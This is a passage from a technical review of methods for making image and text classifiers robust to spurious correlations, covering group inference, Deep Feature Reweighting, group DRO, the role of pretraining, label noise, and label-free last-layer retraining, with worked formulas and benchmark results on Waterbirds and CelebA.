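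Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and 50% of the comparison images. When a classifier that relies on the bird predicts "waterbird", it is right equally often in both sets, so its reward is zero. A classifier that relies on the background is right 95% of the time in the training images and 50% in the comparison images. Its reward, measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between distributions, is about 0.49. Han and Zou add this term because the features also contain the core feature, here the bird, which predicts the label just as well. The reward for relying on the bird stays zero however strongly pretraining represents it.

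GIC recovered more than 60% of the minority examples on all four datasets tested, and more than 80% on three of them. Final accuracy improved less. On Waterbirds, GIC's best version reached 86.3%, compared with 83.8% for JTT in the same paper. When the second stage repeated the inferred minority examples, GIC's groups gave 84.1% and an ERM model's mistakes gave 83.8%. The gap was larger with group DRO as the second stage, at 80.2% against 75.6%.

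GIC needs a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups from the training set. The standard Waterbirds validation set is ideal because it splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. But a fresh sample from the same source as the training data might have the same mix, and GIC would then reduce to ERM. Han and Zou suggest creating a difference by resampling the training set according to an ERM model's mistakes, but this makes the method depend on mistakes again. The inferred groups also don't match human labels exactly. On CelebA, GIC tended to classify women with short hair as men.

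Another approach skips group inference and reduces reliance on the shortcut in a single training run. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* presents high learning rates as one way to do this. However, a high learning rate may be a bad choice for an identification model, which has to stay biased to be useful.

### Testing the error set epoch by epoch

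Researchers can easily check whether mistakes still reveal the minority groups for a given network and dataset before training a second model. They can label the groups in a random sample of training images, fine-tune the identification model, and record recall and precision after each epoch. The images should come from the training set because memorisation shows up only there.

Around 300 labelled images are enough for a first look at data like Waterbirds. About 15 of them will belong to the minority. Model A would misclassify about nine of those and model B one or two, an easily visible difference. The sample contains too few errors to measure precision, but labelling up to 100 more images from the error set gives an estimate to within about five percentage points.

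The measurements suggest what to do next:

- If recall rises to a peak and then falls while precision is well above the minority's share of the data, the network has gone through a shortcut phase and is starting to memorise. The error set from the peak is the one to use.
- If recall is low from the start, the network probably relies on the core feature, and repeating its mistakes may do harm. The same labelled images will show whether the outputs within each class still separate the groups.
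- If recall is high but precision is close to the minority's share, the network is making mistakes for other reasons. Comparing error rates within each class shows whether it is merely avoiding a rare label.

A follow-up study by Joshi and colleagues supports this kind of check. They measured how accurately JTT, EIIL and SPARE assigned labelled validation images to the majority or minority. This accuracy strongly predicted the final worst-group accuracy, though slightly less so for SPARE. Choosing settings this way takes about a hundredth as much computation as training a final network for every combination. On unbalanced data, recall and precision are safer measures than accuracy, because a method that assigns every Waterbirds training image to the majority is 95% accurate.

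A pretrained network is also worth measuring several times within the first epoch, because a brief shortcut phase could end before the epoch does.

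## Is retraining the last layer enough when the features are pretrained?

Methods that collect a network's mistakes work only if the network relies on the shortcut when they collect them. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, doesn't use those mistakes. It keeps the network's features and retrains the last layer on a small set of held-out examples with group labels. The core feature must therefore be decodable, but the order in which the network learned its features doesn't matter.

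### The procedure

DFR starts from a network trained or fine-tuned with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data. It then replaces the last layer:

1. Take the held-out examples, keep everything in the smallest group, and discard examples at random from the other groups until all groups are the same size.
2. Run the network on these examples, record their representations, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
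3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights.
4. Do this ten times with different random balanced subsets, and use the average of the ten sets of weights as the new last layer.

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Waterbirds has only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features, so an unpenalised regression can fit the images using features that have nothing to do with birds. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several regressions helps most on CelebA, where a single regression gives 85% and the average of three gives 88.6%. The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the held-out data and testing on the other half, then refit on all of it.

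DFR also works on text, though less well. It raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy usually falls. On Waterbirds, with test groups weighted as in the training set, it fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird.

Refitting the last layer works better on examples the network has not trained on. Using a balanced subset of the training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. A network that has memorised its few minority images represents them differently from new minority images, so a last layer fitted to the memorised ones transfers badly. Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. When the researchers left the blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer, worst-group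 accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%.

### Why the learning order drops out

In the made-up example from the first section, the first training step changed the background weight 2.7 times as much as the bird weight. In a balanced set of 100 pictures, the background matches the bird in 50 and contradicts it in the other 50, so the updates to the background weight cancel out while the bird weight still gets its full update. When features compete to be learned first, the shortcut's early contribution is a_s² × (2λ − 1). Balancing makes the second factor zero, so the strength of the shortcut no longer matters.

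A formula from Qiu and colleagues describes the situation later in training. Suppose the core feature contributes γ_c to the output in the direction of the correct label, and the shortcut contributes γ_s in the direction of the label it indicates. The average loss is

λ × log(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + (1 − λ) × log(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s)))

With γ_c = 2 and λ = 0.95, the loss is lowest at γ_s = 1.75. The output is then 3.75 on majority examples but only 0.25 on minority ones, so a little noise can cause a mistake on them. At λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at γ_s = 0, and the output is 2 on both groups.

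Qiu and colleagues write that the best shortcut contribution, γ_s, falls to zero as the core contribution, γ_c, grows without limit. But minimising their formula over γ_s gives a minimum above zero, ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.47 at λ = 0.95. Ordinary training therefore never removes the shortcut in this model, but the shortcut matters less relative to the core contribution as γ_c grows. This fits their observation that refitting the last layer helps most early in training.

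In their Boolean tasks, they also sorted the hidden units into those that had learned the core feature and those that had learned the shortcut, then compared the average size of the two groups' last-layer weights.

| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: shortcut | Ratio | Staircase: core | Staircase: shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
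| Refitted on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

Refitting shrinks both kinds of weight, but refitting on balanced data shrinks the shortcut weights almost to zero. The ratio of 57 is approximate because the shortcut weight is rounded to 0.01, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 38 to 114. These networks started from random weights, so the mechanism doesn't depend on pretraining.

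But the learning order can still matter indirectly, because a shortcut that slows the learning of the core feature can leave that feature poorly formed. On the hard staircase task from the previous section, refitting the last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62, while a network trained on balanced data throughout reached 0.76. On the hard Dominoes task, refitting raised it from 0.38 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for balanced training. Refitting therefore closed about a third of the gap on the staircase task and about half on Dominoes. Guessing the groups had made both networks worse.

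### Group DRO mostly changes the last layer

If the damage is in the last layer, a network trained for robustness should have little advantage over one trained normally once both get a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by comparing standard training (ERM) with group DRO, which used the true group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After the last layer was retrained with DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO.

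The pattern was similar on their other image and text datasets. After refitting, none of the robust training methods they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points, even though they had tuned group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks, so group DRO apparently already finds a nearly optimal last layer. The exception was satellite images, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images and refitting helped the network adapt to them.

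Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO improves the weighting of the features but not the features themselves. However, all these networks were pretrained, so their features may be similar partly because they came from pretraining. This is a serious concern on Waterbirds but less so on CelebA, where fine-tuning improved the features a lot, yet group DRO and standard training still produced features of similar quality. Comparing networks trained from random weights would show how much of the similarity comes from pretraining.

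### How much of the success comes from pretraining?

In two control experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the ordinary training set and trained a whole ResNet-50 on only the balanced held-out images. On Waterbirds, the network reached 89.3% when it started from ImageNet weights and 35.6% when it was trained from scratch. On CelebA, the figures were 84.4% and 77.8%. Pretraining therefore added about 54 points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA.

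Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) also did without the balanced data in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They froze pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on the ordinary Waterbirds training set with ERM. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, on SWAG (a much larger collection labeled with hashtags), or on SWAG and then ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the convolutional networks (RegNetY) and vision transformers (ViT).

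| Frozen network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

The best of these classifiers scored slightly higher than the 89.2% that Mehta and colleagues quote for group DRO with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The correlation in the training data was the same for every network, so the improvement must come from the features. The frozen-feature race predicts this improvement if more pretraining strengthens the bird features relative to the background features, though nobody measured those strengths here. Among networks pretrained only on ImageNet, larger size alone improved the score little.

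The title of the paper by Mehta and colleagues overstates the result, because they used group labels on the validation images to choose the learning rate and weight decay. A good extractor was also not enough in the standard case. With frozen ResNet-50 features, a linear classifier reached 69.7% when trained on the skewed data, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% by fitting the classifier on balanced data. Pretraining had supplied the bird feature, but training on skewed data still gave the background too much weight. Stronger networks gain from balanced data too. A ConvNeXt Large in the sweep by Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% with its own last layer and 97.2% after DFR.

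Last-layer retraining can also work without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to sort coloured handwritten digits into five classes, with colour as the shortcut.

| Correlation strength λ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own last layer | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| After DFR | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

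A network trained at λ = 0.995 got every image in its worst group wrong, but retraining only its last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 80%. A network trained with no correlation between colour and digit scored 94.5%.

The stacked Dominoes images are a harder test because the core feature can be much more complex than the shortcut. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, a refitted last layer classified the core image almost as accurately as a network trained on core images alone. It also did better than a last layer fitted to the features of a network trained only to tell 0s from 1s, so training on the stacked images must have taught the network something about the core image. At λ = 1, this advantage remained clear only when the core image was also a digit (99% against 92%). For clothes and vehicles, the features were no better than those learned from 0s and 1s, because training does little to make a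 network learn a second, harder feature when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label.

Another comparison separates the contribution of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all minority images from the first stage of training, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 89.9% on Waterbirds after refitting the last layer, hardly better than the 88.7% from features that had never been fine-tuned. On CelebA it reached 89.0%, compared with 73.1% without fine-tuning. DFR's success on Waterbirds therefore comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining. On CelebA, much of it comes from features learned during fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning images included no blond men.

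### When fine-tuning makes the features worse

Kirichenko and colleagues claim in their title that retraining the last layer is sufficient, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) questions that claim. Retraining the last layer can't be sufficient if fine-tuning has damaged the model's representation of the core feature.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that wrong labels can cause such damage. They distinguish core noise, which makes the label disagree with the core feature, from shortcut noise, which makes the shortcut disagree with the label. In Waterbirds, core noise would be mislabelled birds, and shortcut noise is the 5% of images with the other background. Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. If the variances of the two kinds of noise are η_core² and η_spu², training loss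 is lowest when the share of the prediction that comes from the core feature is

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The network therefore relies more on whichever feature has less noise. Suppose it has a single hidden feature that mixes the core feature, with weight α, and the shortcut, with weight 1 − α. A new last layer can only rescale this mixture. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the shortcut noise, α is 0.8. The last layer must multiply by 1.25 to bring the core feature's weight back to 1, which gives the shortcut a weight of 0.25. If the core noise has four times the variance, α is 0.2, so the last layer must multiply by 5, which gives the shortcut a weight of 4. This adds a lot of noise at test time, when the shortcut carries no information.

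For larger networks of this type, Ye and colleagues prove that when core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the error after refitting the last layer approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. When core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error that can be far above the lowest possible error.

The theory was tested on networks with ImageNet weights by flipping labels. On Dominoes, the effect of fine-tuning on accuracy after refitting the last layer ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on the two noise levels. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning was already harmful when 6% were wrong. At that level, the labels agree with the background in 95% of the images but with the bird in only 94%, so the background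 predicts the labels better than the bird does.

Their remedy is to protect some of the pretrained features. Freeze then Train first selects features without using the labels, through principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the representation varies most. It freezes these features and fine-tunes a second copy of the network to supply the rest. The last layer uses both sets and is again refitted at the end. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues define only two groups, one for each background, so these scores are not comparable with those elsewhere.

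| Wrong labels | All features fine-tuned | Half frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Freezing half the features barely hurt performance with clean labels and prevented most of the drop with noisy ones. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, the frozen features alone did just as well, so fine-tuning added nothing useful. Waterbirds favours freezing because the pretrained bird feature is so good. On CelebA, fine-tuning still helped slightly at 10% noise.

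Label noise probably rarely exceeds shortcut noise in the standard image benchmarks, but it may often do so in text, where many labels are open to dispute. Fine-tuning can also do harm without label noise. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on strongly skewed data, about a third of the damage remained when the last layer was trained on clean images.

Even undamaged features can be too weak for a new last layer to rely on. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge objects more by texture than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a ResNet-50's last layer on ImageNet pictures after an image-styling program had scrambled their textures. This raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0% on pictures where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on the scrambled pictures raises that share to 81.4%.

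### Entangled features

Units that respond to both the bird and the background could also make retraining the last layer less effective. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove background information from frozen representations before training an ordinary linear classifier on the skewed Waterbirds data.

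First they scored each unit by how much it depended on bird pixels relative to background pixels, and kept only the highest-scoring units. Then they tried a linear autoencoder, which recombines the units into three parts. One part has to predict the bird, another has to predict the background, and all three together have to reproduce the original representation. A penalty discourages dependence between the bird and background parts. They trained the autoencoder on data in which all groups were equally common, then gave the classifier only the bird part. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three pretrained networks. The last, DINOv2, was trained on images without labels.

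| Input to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Units that depend most on the bird | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Its 20 main components | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| All units, classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Selecting units helped with the first two networks but not with DINOv2. The 88.6% comes from keeping nearly all of DINOv2's units, and keeping only 100 lowered the score to 79.8%. Bird and background information seem to be spread over the same units in DINOv2, but a linear recombination could still separate them.

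This kind of entanglement is much less of a problem for DFR than for methods that delete units. A linear layer can learn to combine the units itself if its training data are balanced, as the last row shows. Entanglement would be a serious obstacle to DFR if no linear combination could separate the features, but one can in these three networks. The autoencoder gets a result similar to DFR's but needs more labels, because it requires group labels for the whole training set. The reference score of 82.9% for ResNet-50 is lower than the 88.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from frozen features, probably because Darbinyan and colleagues used neither a penalty nor averaging.

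They trained their classifiers to convergence, but note that stochastic gradient descent can find solutions with much better worst-group accuracy, especially if it is stopped early. Mehta and colleagues used gradient descent for 20 epochs and got 69.7% from an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 60.2% here. If the classifier learned the background first and came to rely more on the bird later, stopping early should lower worst-group accuracy. With 2,048 features and only 240 minority images, a classifier that trains for long enough probably fits those images using incidental features, as in the example by Idrissi and colleagues, so fitting them no longer requires relying more on the bird.

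### Retraining without group labels

DFR needs group labels for several hundred examples. Several variants instead infer the groups from the network's behaviour, which requires a form of Just Train Twice's assumption that the network learns the shortcut first. Variants that use held-out examples require only that the finished network relies on the shortcut, because it can't have memorised those examples.

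In the frozen-feature example, the bird's contribution to the signal rises from 4 to 9 as pretraining strengthens the bird feature, while the background's contribution is 3.6 in both columns.

| | Bird slightly stronger | Bird much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Output on majority / minority | 7.6 / 0.4 | 12.6 / 5.4 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.9995 / 0.60 | 0.999997 / 0.996 |
| Loss | 0.0005 / 0.51 | 0.000003 / 0.0045 |

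**Automatic feature reweighting** (AFR) is a 2023 method by Shikai Qiu and others (not the group behind the Boolean dataset). As Kirichenko and colleagues describe it, AFR withholds a random part of the training data and refits the last layer on it, giving more weight to examples with a high loss. With a strong network, the result depends on how the loss determines the weight. Suppose the weight is e^(−γp), where p is the probability of the correct label and γ is a setting. In the first column, γ = 7.35 gives each minority example 19 times the weight of a majority example, which exactly offsets a correlation strength of 0.95. In the second column, the same γ gives each minority example only 3% more weight. Balancing the groups there would take a γ of about 650, which would let any picture with an unclear bird dominate the fit.

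The withheld data may also contain very few minority examples. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set has about 11 waterbirds on land, and a network with 75% accuracy on them would get about three wrong. AFR also still needs group labels on validation data to choose its settings, as Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*.

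**Selective last-layer finetuning**, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, refits the last layer on a selected subset of examples. According to Qiu and colleagues, the subset can be either the examples with the highest loss or those on which an early-stopped network and a later one disagree most, as measured by KL divergence. Selecting only misclassified examples would yield an empty subset in the second column. Ranking examples by loss would still work, because minority examples have the higher loss in both columns.

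Disagreement depends more on the learning order, because it requires the network's behaviour on minority examples to change during training. It should work well if the network first follows the background and later the bird, but a pretrained network may follow the bird from the beginning. If its outputs at the early checkpoint were 3.8 and 0.2, half those in the first column, the KL divergence between the early and late predictions would be about four times as large on majority examples as on minority ones, so the method would select the wrong group.

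Qiu and colleagues tested both selection rules and found that minority examples tended to rank high by loss. But they selected exactly as many examples as there were minority examples in the data, and nobody would know that number without group labels.

Ghaznavi and colleagues propose **loss-based sampling**, which refits the last layer on the k held-out examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class. The high-loss examples stand in for the minority and the low-loss examples for the majority. The method doesn't need an early-stopped network. Because only the ranking matters, it should still work in the second column, where the network makes no mistakes. In real data, however, species that are hard to recognise would also have a high loss, and a stronger bird feature leaves fewer minority examples ranked above them.

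The balance of the selected set depends heavily on k. Suppose a class has 1,000 held-out examples, 50 of them from the minority, and the ranking is perfect. With k = 50, half of the selected set is from the minority. With k = 200, only one eighth is. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that sampling from the two tails can produce a balanced set under simplifying assumptions, including that each group's outputs follow a bell curve.

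To choose k without group labels, they set aside other held-out examples and use EIIL, described in the previous section, to split each class into two subsets. They then pick the k with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing subset. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed between the two subsets of a class by 28.7 percentage points on average. This separation is far from clean but may be enough to choose between values of k. EIIL also uses the ERM network's predictions, so a network that barely relies on the shortcut would weaken this step as well.

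Ghaznavi and colleagues report nearly optimal worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars without group labels. Waterbirds is an easy test for any method that refits on the standard validation set, because that set is evenly split, and refitting on all of it without selecting images would already break the correlation. A held-out sample with the same mix of groups as the training set would show more clearly how much the selection contributes.

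Group labels can also make a model seem more robust than it is if there is a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which a photograph defines the class and a smaller picture below it contains two independent shortcuts, its colour and whether it shows a digit or a piece of clothing. Only the digit-or-clothing shortcut had labels before testing. Methods that made less use of the group labels did better against the two shortcuts together. DFR balances only the labelled groups, so colour would still predict the class in its balanced set. Either shortcut can cause a high loss, so loss-based sampling may counter both. Shortcuts that a network learned in pretraining pose the same problem, because they are unlikely to have labels.
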